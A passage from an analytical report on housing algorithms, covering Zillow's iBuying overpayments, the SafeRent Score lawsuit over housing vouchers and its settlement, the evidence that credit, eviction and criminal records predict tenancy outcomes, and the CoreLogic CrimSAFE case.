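Buchak and colleagues note that other iBuyers appear to have bought fewer homes in late 2021, while Zillow kept expanding. This suggests that the market alone did not cause Zillow's losses, since companies facing the same conditions could cut back. The researchers decline to speculate about why Zillow didn't.

Individual sales show that Zillow overpaid, but not why. Fortune (2022) traced a house near Cincinnati that its owners had listed for $338,500. Zillow paid $350,000, relisted it for $366,000 and sold it three months later for $329,000. The model might have missed a defect, the growth forecast might have been too high, or a manager might have raised the offer. *Zillow’s house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021) describes a Bank of America study of more than 300 homes that found large overpayments in some cities. That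 study doesn't show why Zillow overpaid either, and it covered only homes that Zillow had put up for sale and not yet sold.

To separate the causes, an auditor would need Zillow's internal records of each home's model price, any overlay, the final offer and the owner's response, along with later sale prices for homes whose owners refused. If the model had overvalued homes whose owners accepted but not those whose owners refused, adverse selection would be the likely cause. If it had overvalued both groups about equally, the growth forecast would be a better explanation. The overlay would be the difference between the model's price and the offer.

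A trial might have made some of these records public. Bishop (2026), in *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*, reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's challenge to the investors' class action on October 5, 2026, and that the company agreed later that month to pay $212.5 million to settle it. If a judge approves the settlement, no jury will decide whether the allegations about overlays are true.

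### When an estimate changes the price

A published estimate can also influence the sale price it is supposed to predict. An owner may set the asking price close to the Zestimate, and buyers may use the Zestimate to judge whether that price is fair. The sale price then becomes training data for later valuation models. Where Zillow used the Zestimate as its initial offer, the influence was more direct, because the estimate became the recorded sale price if the owner accepted.

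This feedback can make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a home would sell for $300,000 if nobody saw an estimate, but a website values it at $330,000. If each 1% of overestimation raises the sale price by 0.3%, the home sells for $309,000. The error measured against that price is 6.8% instead of 10%, although the model is no better at estimating what the home is worth.

Whether the error lasts depends on how strongly prices and estimates respond to each other:

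error after one round = original error × response of prices to estimates × response of later estimates to prices

If the two responses are 0.3 and 0.5, an error of 10% shrinks to 1.5% after one round and about 0.2% after two. The error would persist only if the product of the two responses were about 1. The responses are hard to measure because estimates and prices also move together when a model is accurate. One solution is to study what happens when a company updates its algorithm, as Zillow did in June 2021, because the update changes the estimates but not the homes.

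An iBuyer's purchases can also affect the prices of homes it never buys. Buchak and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design to compare changes in places that iBuyers entered with changes over the same period in places they did not. Prices rose and homes sold faster after iBuyers arrived, even in sales without an iBuyer. Whether iBuyer purchases or website estimates raise prices, the higher prices enter the sales records that valuation models learn from. The house near Cincinnati, for example, sold twice a few months apart, for $350,000 and then $329,000. If the second price is closer to its real value, a model that learned only from the first would overvalue similar homes by about 6%.

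## What did the SafeRent Score leave out for renters with housing vouchers?

The SafeRent Score is a number from 200 to 800 that landlords use to accept or reject rental applicants. Two Massachusetts renters sued its developer, SafeRent Solutions, alleging that the score relied heavily on credit history and did not account for housing vouchers, which pay much of the holder's rent. Even if such a score correctly ranks applicants by how likely they are to miss a payment, it can overstate how much a landlord could lose by renting to a voucher holder. SafeRent denied wrongdoing and settled in 2024. No court ruled on whether the score was valid or discriminatory.

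### Two rejected applications

In May 2021 Mary Louis applied for an apartment at Granada Highlands, a complex in Malden, Massachusetts. Her voucher would have covered nearly 70% of the rent, according to the National Consumer Law Center (2022), one of the organizations that represented her. The property manager, Metropolitan Management Group, rejected her because her SafeRent Score was below its minimum. Louis appealed and offered landlord and employment references. Metropolitan replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the screening result. She ended up in an apartment that cost $200 a month more, in an area with a high crime rate. These are Louis's allegations, as summarized by Judge Angel Kelley (2023) in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss*, and they were never tested at trial.

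The other renter, Monica Douglas, had a voucher that paid about 57% of her rent. A different manager rejected her over her credit history and a housing court record. Douglas said she had got the eviction on her record because she could not move out quickly enough when a landlord wanted to offer her home to a relative. She appealed with help from a local housing group, and the manager accepted her.

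Both women are Black, and they sued on behalf of themselves and other voucher holders. The Community Action Agency of Somerville, a nonprofit that helps voucher holders find housing, joined the lawsuit.

### What went into the score

SafeRent, formerly CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, is the company behind the CrimSAFE criminal record filter. The SafeRent Score is a separate product. In their *Amended Complaint* (2022), the plaintiffs compiled a list of the score's inputs from the company's marketing material: credit bureau data and scores, bankruptcies, past-due accounts, payment performance and eviction history. SafeRent advertised that it weighted these factors by how well they predicted "lease performance", but it did not publish the weights. It told landlords that tenants with high scores "pay on time, treat the property with care, and stay for longer periods".

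Landlords chose the minimum score, for example 500. They could also set a band just below it, such as 450 to 499, and accept applicants in that band on conditions such as a larger deposit. They could not change the formula, and according to the plaintiffs they did not receive the credit details behind a score. Staff at one property wrote of rejected applicants, "We do not know why they were denied", except that their scores were too low.

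The plaintiffs alleged that SafeRent gave no weight to vouchers. In Massachusetts in 2021, public agencies paid landlords an average of $1,159 a month for each voucher holder, while the tenants spent an average of $423 on rent and utilities. The agencies therefore covered at least 73% of the rent.

Later filings partly support the allegation. SafeRent kept no data on which applicants had vouchers, according to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Support of Their Unopposed Motion to Certify the Classes* (2024). It therefore could not have checked from its own records how well the score worked for voucher holders. To notify the people the settlement covered, SafeRent had to hand over a list of more than 18,000 applicants with low scores, and claimants then had to document their voucher or swear that they had held one.

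SafeRent sold "market," "affordable" and "no-credit" versions of the score, and many landlords used the affordable version for applicants with vouchers. That version may have made some general allowance for subsidized tenants, but outsiders cannot tell because SafeRent explained the differences to the plaintiffs' lawyers only in confidential documents.

### How a voucher changes the landlord's risk

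Suppose the rent is $1,500 and a voucher pays $1,100 of it, leaving the tenant to pay $400. Assume that the agency pays its part every month, even when the tenant does not. The landlord's expected loss is then:

expected monthly loss = chance that the tenant's share goes unpaid × tenant's share

| Applicant | Chance that the tenant's share goes unpaid | Tenant's share | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
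| No voucher | 10% | $1,500 | $150 |
| Voucher | 10% | $400 | $40 |
| Voucher | 20% | $400 | $80 |

The first two applicants are equally likely to miss a payment, but the landlord expects to lose almost four times as much on the first, who has no voucher. The third is twice as likely to miss a payment as the first, so a score that ranked people perfectly by that chance would put the third applicant last, even though the landlord expects to lose only about half as much on that tenant as on the first. A voucher holder's chance of missing a payment would have to reach 37.5% before the expected loss matched the first applicant's $150.

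The result holds even if the agency sometimes misses a payment. If it failed to pay in 1% of months, the expected loss on the second applicant would rise from $40 to $51. The voucher would stop reducing the expected loss only if the agency missed 10% of its payments, the same rate as the tenant.

Other costs matter more, because a landlord who evicts a tenant pays for lawyers, repairs and an empty apartment, however small the tenant's share of the rent. If each missed payment brings an average of $700 in such costs, the expected loss is $220 for both the applicant without a voucher (10% of $2,200) and the voucher holder with a 20% chance of missing a payment (20% of $1,100). If the extra costs average more than $700, the voucher holder is the riskier tenant, and ranking by the chance of a missed payment puts these two in the right order. If both have a 10% chance of missing a payment, the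 voucher holder is still the safer tenant, by $110 a month.

A voucher may also reduce the chance of a missed payment, because the agency pays more when the tenant's income falls. If a voucher holder lost half her income and her share of the rent fell in proportion, she would owe $200 instead of $400, while a tenant without a voucher would still owe $1,500. Someone who fell behind on a credit card after losing a job may therefore be much less likely to fall behind on subsidized rent, even after another job loss.

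In principle, a landlord could correct for all this by setting a lower minimum score for voucher holders. In the example, a landlord willing to risk $150 a month could accept a 10% chance of a missed payment from most applicants and a 37.5% chance from this voucher holder. But to set those minimums, the landlord would have to know the chance of nonpayment at each score. In its promotional material, SafeRent offered only a ranking, telling landlords they could generally expect an applicant with a score of 395 to do better than one with 385.

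### Was the target wrong?

The plaintiffs argued that credit scores are meant to predict whether a borrower will fall 90 days behind on a loan, not whether a tenant will pay rent. This is a fair criticism of a landlord who relies on a credit score alone. But credit history was one of the SafeRent Score's inputs, so the argument does not show that the score had the wrong target. A developer can fit a model to past rent payments and include credit history as an input if it improves the predictions.

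SafeRent advertised its score as a predictor of "lease performance", which could mean several things. If SafeRent fitted the model to a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a tenant defaulted on the lease, then a default on a $400 share of the rent counted the same as a default on $1,500. Even perfect predictions of that outcome would misstate the landlord's financial risk, so choosing it as the target would be a specification failure. If the target was the amount of rent left unpaid, omitting the voucher only made the predictions less accurate. Finding out which target SafeRent used would require its records of how it built the model.

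The score's advertised goal was also broader than rent payment. A voucher does not ensure that a tenant looks after the apartment or stays for years, so a landlord could reasonably want a score that covers those things too. But such a score would need separate evidence that credit history predicts them.

### SafeRent's defense

SafeRent Solutions (2022) asked the court to dismiss the case, pointing out that voucher holders still owe part of the rent. It argued that a landlord may reasonably worry that an applicant with poor credit will not pay that part. A handbook from the US housing department, HUD, permits owners of subsidized housing to check applicants' credit and reject them for a poor credit history.

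As the example shows, the first point justifies some attention to a voucher holder's credit, but not treating a $400 obligation like a $1,500 one. The handbook also carries less weight than SafeRent suggested. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2023) noted that the handbook was written for a different housing program. HUD's guidebook for the voucher program suggests that landlords consider how applicants have paid their rent and utilities and cared for their homes, and does not mention credit scores.

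SafeRent's objections to the statistics were stronger. The plaintiffs had cited median credit scores of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for White consumers. These figures describe the whole population, while the people suing all had vouchers. Local agencies can refuse someone a voucher because of poor credit, so voucher holders might have better credit than other people with low incomes. The plaintiffs also had no figures comparing how often landlords rejected voucher holders of different races. Finally, SafeRent argued that other parts of the formula might offset any racial gap caused by credit history.

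SafeRent said that it did not make housing decisions. Landlords set the minimum scores and could make exceptions, as Douglas's manager had done. The plaintiffs answered that landlords had to choose a minimum without knowing how SafeRent calculated the score, and that some, like Metropolitan, treated the result as final.

### The 2023 ruling

The federal Fair Housing Act covers race but does not list voucher holders as a protected group. Massachusetts law protects both. The plaintiffs therefore claimed racial discrimination under both laws and discrimination against voucher holders under state law alone. Both were disparate impact claims, and nobody accused SafeRent of intending to discriminate.

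If leaving out vouchers makes a score overstate the risk of every voucher holder, and Black and Hispanic renters are more likely to hold vouchers, the omission will widen the racial gap in rejections even if the score treats all voucher holders the same way. In a statement filed in January 2023, the U.S. Department of Justice described this as one of two ways the score allegedly caused a disparity. The other was its use of credit history. The department argued that the Fair Housing Act applies to tenant screening companies and that SafeRent was demanding too much evidence too early. It took no position on whether SafeRent had broken the law.

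On July 26, 2023, Kelley let the housing discrimination claims proceed. At this stage a judge must assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decide only whether they make a plausible case. She ruled that a company can be liable without being a landlord because the Fair Housing Act is concerned with the consequences of an action. If, as the plaintiffs alleged, SafeRent alone controlled the formula and landlords relied on the result, then SafeRent "effectively controls the decision".

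Kelley also accepted the plaintiffs' reasoning that if lower credit scores make rejection more likely, and Black and Hispanic renters and voucher holders tend to have lower scores, a policy that relies on those scores will predictably reject more of them. She added that the risk is greater if the policy does not account for how a voucher affects a tenant's ability to pay. She did not require the plaintiffs to know the weight of each factor, because SafeRent kept the weights secret. She left for later the question of whether credit history or something else caused any disparity.

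The judge dismissed the plaintiffs' separate consumer protection claims because they had not alleged conduct egregious enough to count as unfair under state law. She also distinguished the CoreLogic case, which involved a different product and had already gone to trial. The company later won that case again on appeal.

At trial, the plaintiffs would have had to replace the inference about credit scores with evidence about actual applicants, which would have been difficult because SafeRent had no records of applicants' race or voucher status. Instead, both sides agreed to mediation before formal discovery, when each side could have demanded the other's documents and questioned its witnesses.

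### What SafeRent agreed to do

The parties filed their *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) in March 2024. For five years, what SafeRent may send a landlord depends on which version of the score the landlord uses:

| Version used | What SafeRent may provide |
|---|---|
| Affordable | A report with the underlying information, but no tenant screening score and no accept-or-decline recommendation based on one |
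| Market or no-credit, if the landlord certifies that the applicant does not currently receive a publicly funded voucher for the rental | A score and a recommendation |
| Market or no-credit, without that certification | The same limited report as for the affordable version |

The same limits apply to any comparable version that SafeRent creates later. The company must also train or instruct landlords on the changes and on how the versions differ.

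SafeRent can put a score back on the restricted reports only if an outside organization has found it valid "when used for voucher-holders". That organization must be the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, unless SafeRent and the plaintiffs' lawyers agree on a similar one. This applies to a revised SafeRent Score and to other companies' tenant screening scores. Another company may instead have its own score validated by an organization that both sides accept, and the plaintiffs' lawyers may not unreasonably reject a legitimate and reliable organization.

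The agreement's validation clause does not say what "valid" means, because the agreement never defines the word. A reviewer might ask whether the score predicts missed payments as well for voucher holders as for other tenants. A score could pass that test and still rank a voucher holder with a 20% chance of missing a $400 payment below an applicant with a 10% chance of missing a $1,500 one, even though the landlord's expected loss is $80 for the voucher holder and $150 for the other applicant. To catch this, the reviewer would have to compare scores with landlords' actual losses.

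The agreement also lets SafeRent pass on an ordinary credit score from another company, such as a FICO score or VantageScore, if it names the source. A landlord can therefore reject a voucher holder for a low credit score, which also ignores vouchers and may suit the landlord's purpose less well than the score the settlement removed. SafeRent also does not have to investigate whether an applicant has a voucher, so the limits on the market and no-credit versions depend on landlords certifying truthfully.

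The clause that sets out these changes does not mention a state, but the plaintiffs' lawyers have described its benefits for voucher holders in Massachusetts, where everyone entitled to a payment had applied for housing.

### The money and the final approval

SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million. Of this, $1.175 million went into a fund for rejected voucher holders, which also covered administrative costs and awards of up to $10,000 each for Louis and Douglas. Their lawyers could request up to the remaining $1.1 million in fees and costs, and any part the court did not award would go into the fund.

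SafeRent estimated that between 3,300 and 4,200 people qualified. If all of them had filed claims, the average payment would have been roughly $240 to $320, a little more than one month of the extra rent Louis said she had to pay. The average would have been higher if fewer people had filed.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts approved the settlement on November 20, 2024. Its *Final Approval Order* (2024) bars anyone from using the settlement as evidence that the allegations were true or that SafeRent was at fault. SafeRent told Fortune (2024) that it "continues to believe the SRS Scores comply with all applicable laws" but that litigation is time-consuming and expensive.

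### Has SafeRent complied?

The five years began when SafeRent certified to the plaintiffs' lawyers that it had made the changes, which it had to do within twelve months of signing the agreement. If it met that deadline, the limits will expire by about March 2030. During the five years, either side can bring a dispute about the agreement back to the court.

The terms on SafeRent's practices require this certification but do not require public reports. Cohen Milstein, the plaintiffs' law firm, lists the matter as a past case. As of July 2026, its page *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al* showed no compliance report and no development after the November 2024 approval. Without published figures, outsiders cannot check how often SafeRent withholds a score, whether any new score has passed validation, or whether landlords now accept more applicants with vouchers.

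## Do credit, eviction and criminal records predict how a tenancy turns out?

Some of these records help predict how a tenancy turns out, but the effects are often small and there is little public evidence. In a Minnesota study of more than 10,000 households, most types of conviction had no detectable link to how a tenancy ended. Many eviction filings never lead to an eviction. Most of the evidence on credit scores comes from companies that sell scores. Nearly all of this evidence covers only tenants whom a landlord accepted, so it can't show how rejected applicants would have behaved. Restricting the use of these records also carries risks. After Minneapolis did so, a study found that large landlords there became less likely to answer inquiries from people with African American or Somali names than from people with White names.

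### What landlords want to know

A landlord wants a tenant who will pay the rent, look after the home, get along with the neighbors and stay for the whole lease. The records in a screening report are about other things. A credit report mostly covers loans. An eviction filing means a landlord went to court, an arrest means the police suspected someone, and a conviction may be for something done decades ago.

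Some vendors offer to predict how a tenancy will turn out. TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing* (2024) surveyed 400 California landlords and found that almost two-thirds had received reports with an AI-generated score or recommendation. About 20% had received predictions of outcomes such as late rent or early departure.

### Credit scores and past rent

TransUnion, a large credit bureau, warns in *How Student Loan Stress Is Reshaping the Rental Market* that ordinary credit scores can miss eviction risk and rent payment. It reports that the share of consumers at least 90 days behind on student loans rose from 1.4% in December 2024 to 32% in May 2025. Much of the increase came from loan servicers resuming reports of missed payments after a pandemic-era pause. A landlord with a fixed minimum score would therefore have started rejecting some people whose finances had barely changed.

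TransUnion has a commercial reason to make this point, because it sells a rental score called ResidentScore. TransUnion says it built the score from the rental results of 3.7 million people and that it predicts eviction 15% better than a traditional credit score. A landlord can't tell how much this would help without knowing how the company measured "better". For example, if rejecting the fifth of tenants with the lowest credit scores would have avoided 40% of evictions, a 15% improvement might mean that rejecting the lowest fifth by ResidentScore would have avoided 46%.

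Eviction is also an imperfect target for such a score. Humphries, Nelson and colleagues (2024) studied landlords' payment ledgers in areas with high eviction rates for *Nonpayment and Eviction in the Rental Housing Market*, and found that missed rent was common, landlords often tolerated it, and tenants often caught up. Landlords tended to wait for tenants who were likely to recover, and most of the tenants they evicted were unlikely to resume paying. An eviction is therefore a sign of serious trouble, but it also depends on the landlord's patience. If two tenants each miss two payments and only one landlord goes to court, a model trained on evictions treats one tenant as a failure and the other as a success.

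Past rent payments are closer to what a landlord wants to know. MultifamilyBiz's *Top Seven Reasons to Use Rental Payment History*, an undated trade article, claims that renters with three or more late or bounced payments default more than twice as often as those with two or fewer. That fits the ledger study, in which a single missed payment was often temporary. But much of the recent work on rent data tests whether it predicts defaults on credit, which helps lenders more than landlords. For example, VantageScore, which sells credit scores, reports that adding on-time rent payments to its model identified 11% more of these defaults. No independent study comparing credit scores with later rent payments appears to be public.

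### Eviction filings

Landlords in the United States file about 3.6 million eviction cases a year. The outcomes vary greatly by place, and a score that gives every filing the same weight doesn't account for this. In Washington, D.C., courts dismissed 69% of the nonpayment cases filed in 2018, and only 5.5% ended with the tenant's forced removal, according to Shelterforce's *Tenant Screening Companies Profit from Eviction Records Driving Housing Insecurity* (2022). *The "Scarlet E"* (Liao, Ortuzar and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier estimates that in Cook County, Illinois, about two-thirds of filings between 2000 and 2016 led to an eviction order and about a quarter to an eviction by the sheriff.

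A dismissed eviction case may well mean that the rent was late, since many cases end because the tenant pays. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Nonpayment and Eviction in the Rental Housing Market* (2024) reports that 90% of evicted tenants in the ledger data owed at least a month's rent when the landlord filed. But many tenants pay late without being taken to court, and some landlords file repeatedly against the same tenant to collect rent and late fees, without planning to evict them. A filing therefore partly reflects the previous landlord's habits, which have no bearing on how the tenant will treat the next landlord.

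### Convictions and arrests

*Success in Housing* (Warren, 2019) is unusual because it links criminal records to how tenancies turned out. Four nonprofit housing providers in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area commissioned the study after finding little existing research. It covers 10,509 of their households between March 2010 and June 2017. In 28% of these households, at least one adult had a conviction for a felony or a non-traffic misdemeanor.

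Warren counted a tenancy's outcome as negative if the household left because of a lease violation, nonpayment or a similar problem. About 14% of tenancies ended this way, including 8% for behavior that violated the lease, 3% for leaving without notice and 2% for nonpayment. Households with convictions tended to be younger and poorer, so Warren used a regression to compare them with otherwise similar households. A household with these characteristics but no conviction had a 17% chance of a negative outcome.

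Of 15 types of offense, 11 had no statistically significant effect. The other four raised the risk: by 9 percentage points for major drug offenses, 6 for property offenses such as theft, 5 for assault and 4 for fraud. The age of the conviction mattered as well:

| Time between conviction and move-in | Negative outcome, felony | Negative outcome, misdemeanor |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 years | 27% | 22% |
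| 2 to 5 years | 24% | 18% |
| 5 to 7 years | 19% | 20% |
| Over 7 years | 15% | 18% |

Only the two highest felony figures and the highest misdemeanor figure differ significantly from 17%. A landlord who rejected 100 households with a felony from the past two years would avoid about 27 negative outcomes but also turn away 73 households that would not have had one. Other facts about a household mattered more than most convictions. For example, households with two or more adults and children had a risk 24 points lower than a single adult under 65.

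An offense category with no statistically significant effect may still add risk. About 170 households had a conviction for "other violent offenses", a category that includes robbery and homicide. Their estimated extra risk was 4 points, but with so few households the margin of error was roughly 6 points either way, so the true figure could be around 10. The study had too few tenants with arson or major sex crimes on their records to estimate the risk for those offenses.

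Warren argues that the results probably overstate the effect of a conviction, because the data did not include addiction, mental illness, employment or past housing problems. If addiction leads both to convictions and to lost housing, the regression attributes some of addiction's effect to the conviction. On the other hand, the providers had already screened these tenants, and the people they rejected may have been riskier. Many of the buildings also offered support services that an ordinary landlord doesn't provide. Wilder Research, which ran the study, cautions in *Criminal Background's Impact on Housing Success* that the results may not apply to market-rate housing.

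Landlords often justify criminal screening with studies of reoffending, but the housing department, HUD, notes that rearrest may be a poor guide to housing problems. Someone rearrested for driving without a license may be a good tenant. Arrests are even weaker evidence, since only 18.9% of felony arrests in New York in 2019 led to final convictions, according to figures in *Which Information Matters* (So 2022).

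### Errors in the records

All of this assumes that the records are correct. Porton, Gromis and Desmond (2021), in *Inaccuracies in Eviction Records*, examined 3.6 million court records from 12 states and found that, on average, 22% were ambiguous about how the case ended or misrepresented the tenant's eviction history. Screening companies can also make mistakes when they match records to people. Eviction Lab's *The Scarlet E* describes Randy Dillard Jr., whom landlords turned away because an automated search had attached his father's eviction case to him.

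Federal agencies have acted against such errors. In December 2020 AppFolio, which sells property management software, agreed to pay $4.25 million to settle a case brought on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC alleged that AppFolio had passed on another company's criminal and eviction records without taking reasonable steps to check them, so some reports contained records of people other than the applicant. In October 2023 TransUnion's rental screening business agreed to pay $15 million to settle a case brought by the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The agencies alleged that its reports had included sealed eviction cases, listed the same case more than once, and omitted or misstated outcomes.

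Better matching and more complete court data would fix these input errors, but not a wrong objective. Suppose a company attaches every eviction filing to the right person and reports every dismissal correctly. If its score deducts 50 points for any filing, whatever the outcome of the case, a tenant who won in court still loses 50 points.

The two problems can look the same to a rejected applicant, but they need different remedies. Dillard needed the company to remove his father's case. A tenant with a genuine but dismissed filing has no error to dispute, so the landlord or the vendor would have to change the rule.

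### Why rejected applicants leave no evidence

Tenancy outcomes exist only for applicants who were accepted. This problem, known as selective labels, affects both the training of a tenant score and any later test of it.

Suppose 100 people with an eviction filing apply to a landlord, who accepts the ten with the best references. One of the ten stops paying, so the observed default rate is 10%. The rate for the whole group is:

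overall rate = share accepted × rate among accepted + share rejected × rate among rejected

Nobody observes the last term. If none of the 90 rejected applicants would have defaulted, the overall default rate is 1%. If all of them would have, it is 91%. More data from accepted tenants would help estimate their 10% default rate more precisely, but it wouldn't narrow that range.

The bias can run in either direction. Because the landlord picked applicants with good references, the 90 rejected applicants may be riskier than the ten accepted, and a model trained on the ten would then be too lenient. But if references barely predict payment, the 90 may be just as safe, and the landlord has turned away about 80 good tenants. The landlord doesn't see a mistake in either case, because a wrongly rejected applicant never appears in the data as someone who paid.

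Selective labels also make it easier to justify raising a cutoff than lowering it. A landlord with a minimum score of 500 can look up how tenants who scored between 500 and 550 behaved and decide whether 550 would have been a better minimum. The landlord can't do the same for a minimum of 450, because applicants who scored between 450 and 500 never became tenants.

Landlords' screening can also distort comparisons between vendors' scores. If most landlords have already rejected applicants with low credit scores, the remaining tenants have fairly similar ones, and the credit score will seem to predict little among them. A new score that uses other information will look better by comparison. Some of the 15% advantage that TransUnion claims for ResidentScore could come from this effect, depending on how the company ran its test.

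Lenders have the same difficulty and sometimes estimate what rejected borrowers would have done, a practice called reject inference. The estimates depend on assumptions that the lender's own data can't confirm. Screening companies may have an advantage, because a person rejected by one landlord often rents from another. A company that collects payment records from many landlords could find some of those people later. It would still miss anyone who was rejected by every landlord or moved in with relatives.

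### Designs that get around the problem

The cleanest solution is to accept some applicants at random. A large landlord could approve one in ten applicants just below its cutoff and compare their payments with those of other tenants. The landlord would bear the cost of any extra defaults, but the trial would directly measure the cutoff's effect.

Researchers can also use differences in leniency. Suppose two managers at the same company handle similar applicants:

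| Manager | Applicants accepted, of 100 | Default rate among tenants | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60 | 5% | 3.0 |
| Lenient | 80 | 6% | 4.8 |

The lenient manager accepts 20 more people and has 1.8 more defaults, so about 9% of the extra tenants defaulted. The company can then decide whether a 9% risk justifies rejecting them. This comparison works only if chance determines which manager an applicant gets, if the lenient manager would accept everyone the strict one does, and if both treat tenants alike afterward. It also doesn't measure the risk of applicants whom both managers refuse. Landlords with different minimum scores can be compared in a similar way, but their buildings and applicants may differ as well.

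Changes in the law also provide evidence. Illinois sealed new eviction cases from May 17, 2021, and made new filings public again from April 1, 2022. Liao and colleagues compared tenants whose landlords filed for eviction before and after the 2022 change. They first checked which cases appeared in a commercial screening database. Only 0.4% of cases sealed at filing did, and the share rose by 67.6 percentage points once new filings were public. Cases that were public at first and sealed later were nearly always in the database, so sealing them later did little to keep them out of it.

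Tenants with public filings were 5.5 percentage points more likely to move within a year, an increase of about 19%, and 3.1 points more likely to move in with friends or family. The researchers found no effect on their use of homelessness services. The increase in shared housing suggests that the records made it harder for these tenants to rent.

The study did not measure whether tenants paid their rent. With payment ledgers, the same design could test whether the records predict this. Landlords who couldn't see a filing presumably accepted some people they would otherwise have rejected. If those people paid as reliably as the landlords' other new tenants, the filing would have been a poor reason to refuse them.

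### How landlords read a report

The effect of a record also depends on how the report presents it. So recruited 209 people online who said they were landlords, most of them with fewer than ten units, and gave each of them 25 invented screening reports. All the applicants had similar credit scores. Some had no records, some had a less serious record (such as a dismissed eviction case, an arrest or a misdemeanor), and some had an eviction order, a felony or a sex offense. The reports came in three formats. Converting the results of So's regression into percentages gives these acceptance rates:

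| Format | No record | Less serious record | More serious record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says only that a record exists | 92% | 74% | 73% |
| Gives the details | 95% | 72% | 60% |
| Shows a risk level, with details behind a link | 95% | 62% | 39% |

Details did not help applicants with less serious records. Landlords who saw the details of eviction records accepted 74% of applicants with a filing or a dismissed case and 68% of those with an eviction order, but the difference was not statistically significant. They distinguished more clearly between criminal records. In written explanations, nearly half said they rejected anyone with any eviction record, and 60% said they weighed the details of criminal records.

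The risk level contained no new information, since So had assigned it from the same facts that were in the details, but it had a large effect. In So's interpretation, this is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's judgment over other available evidence. Another explanation is that landlords didn't bother to click the link, since this format hid the details as well as adding a label. The result for the applicant is the same either way, and a vendor could avoid it by showing the outcome of a case next to the score.

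So's experiment is limited because the landlords had no money at stake and could not be verified as owners of rental property. The sample also included few large companies, which rely more on automated screening.

### The case for screening

Landlords can lose a lot of money on a bad tenancy. In the ledger data, more than 30% of tenants owed at least two months' rent and 14% owed at least five. A small landlord with a mortgage may struggle to absorb that loss. Other tenants also suffer when a neighbor is violent. Screening restrictions may also raise rents if landlords charge everyone more to cover risks they can't check. NMHC (2025), a study by a trade group for apartment owners, found that some of the rental regulations it examined raised rents. City Journal, an opinion magazine, puts the rent increase from banning background screening at about 3%, apparently based on the same study.

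A landlord who can't check an applicant's record may rely on stereotypes about the applicant's race, which economists call statistical discrimination. Some studies of employers who could no longer ask job applicants about convictions found that callbacks for young Black men fell, while others found little effect.

Gorzig and Rho (2025), in *The impact of renter protection policies on rental housing discrimination*, tested this in Minneapolis. From June 1, 2020, the city barred landlords with more than 15 units from using credit scores, evictions more than three years old, misdemeanors more than three years old and most felonies more than seven years old. Neighboring St. Paul could serve as a comparison because it introduced nearly the same rules nine months later. Between January 2020 and February 2021, the researchers answered rental ads with emails from invented people whose names suggested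 they were White, African American or Somali American. They counted how often landlords replied positively, for example by offering a viewing. McKay and Leo (2023), in *Unintended consequences of limiting rental screening*, mention more than 6,700 listings, but the main estimates are based on 1,429 emails to large landlords.

Before the rules, Minneapolis landlords treated the three groups about equally. Afterward, a gap opened between White names and the others. In St. Paul the gap moved the other way. The table shows the change in positive replies relative to White names, in percentage points:

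| Names | Minneapolis | St. Paul | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somali American | −15.8 | +19.2 | −35.0 |
| African American | −17.8 | +13.0 | −30.8 |

The details are consistent with the rules having caused the change. The change was concentrated in homes with at least two bedrooms, where landlords had most often advertised the criteria that the city banned. The share of ads for these homes that ruled out people with criminal records fell from 10.6% to 4.5%, and the share with a minimum credit score fell from 8.9% to 2.3%. The change was also larger for men and in areas with more reported crime.

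The size of the effect is much less certain. Around half of the difference between the cities comes from St. Paul, where no new rules applied yet. Gorzig and Rho suggest that landlords there may have become more conscious of racism after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on May 25, 2020, a week before the rules took effect. If so, the murder might have changed landlords' behavior differently in the two cities. The result held when the researchers left out the part of Minneapolis with the most property damage, but the murder could have affected landlords anywhere in the city. Only 485 of the emails were sent after the rules took effect. In Minneapolis alone, the margin of error for Somali names runs from almost no change to a drop of about 31 points.

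A statewide ban on most evictions, which began in March 2020, may have made landlords more cautious. *Enforcement Risk and Screening in Rental Markets*, a nationwide experiment with more than 25,000 inquiries, found that property managers discriminated more against African American applicants while they could not enforce evictions. The statewide ban covered both cities, so it can't easily explain why they diverged. But Gorzig and Rho acknowledge that it could have made the Minneapolis rules more harmful than they would be in normal times.

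The study measured replies to a first email, not leases, so it could not detect any gains from the rules later in the process for people with old convictions or low credit scores. There seems to be no published response to the study, and nobody has repeated it in Minneapolis under ordinary conditions.

If landlords fall back on stereotypes when they lose information, giving them more relevant information may work better than only taking some away. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) recommends that landlords look at an applicant's bank cash flow instead of setting a minimum credit score, and that they invite applicants to explain a record before deciding. Cash flow reflects the ability to pay rent more directly than a years-old card debt does, but a landlord would still need to check whether it predicts what tenants later pay.

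## Who is responsible when a landlord chooses the screening criteria?

A federal appeals court ruled in 2026 that responsibility lies mainly with the landlord. CoreLogic's CrimSAFE flags the kinds of criminal record that a landlord selects. In 2016 a Connecticut property manager used it to turn away a severely disabled man over a pending shoplifting charge, which his mother later got withdrawn. The judges held that the manager's choices had caused the refusal, so CoreLogic was not liable for housing discrimination. They did not decide whether the criteria made sense, or whether a company that designs its own score would be liable.

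### Mikhail Arroyo's application

In July 2015 an accident left Mikhail Arroyo unable to walk, talk or care for himself. By April 2016 he was ready to leave a nursing home, and his mother, Carmen, asked to move to a larger apartment in her building so he could live with her. WinnResidential, which managed the building and more than 120,000 apartments nationwide, ran his details through CrimSAFE. The report read "Record(s) Found". The US District Court for the District of Connecticut found in *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr, et al. v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023) that the leasing agent told Carmen he had been refused and gave her CoreLogic's phone number.

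Carmen did not learn until December that the record was a retail theft charge in Pennsylvania. She sent her son's medical history to the court there, which confirmed in April 2017 that the charge had been withdrawn. By then she had filed a complaint against WinnResidential with a state agency. WinnResidential accepted Mikhail that June, almost fourteen months after refusing him, and later agreed to pay $50,000 and train its staff in fair housing law.

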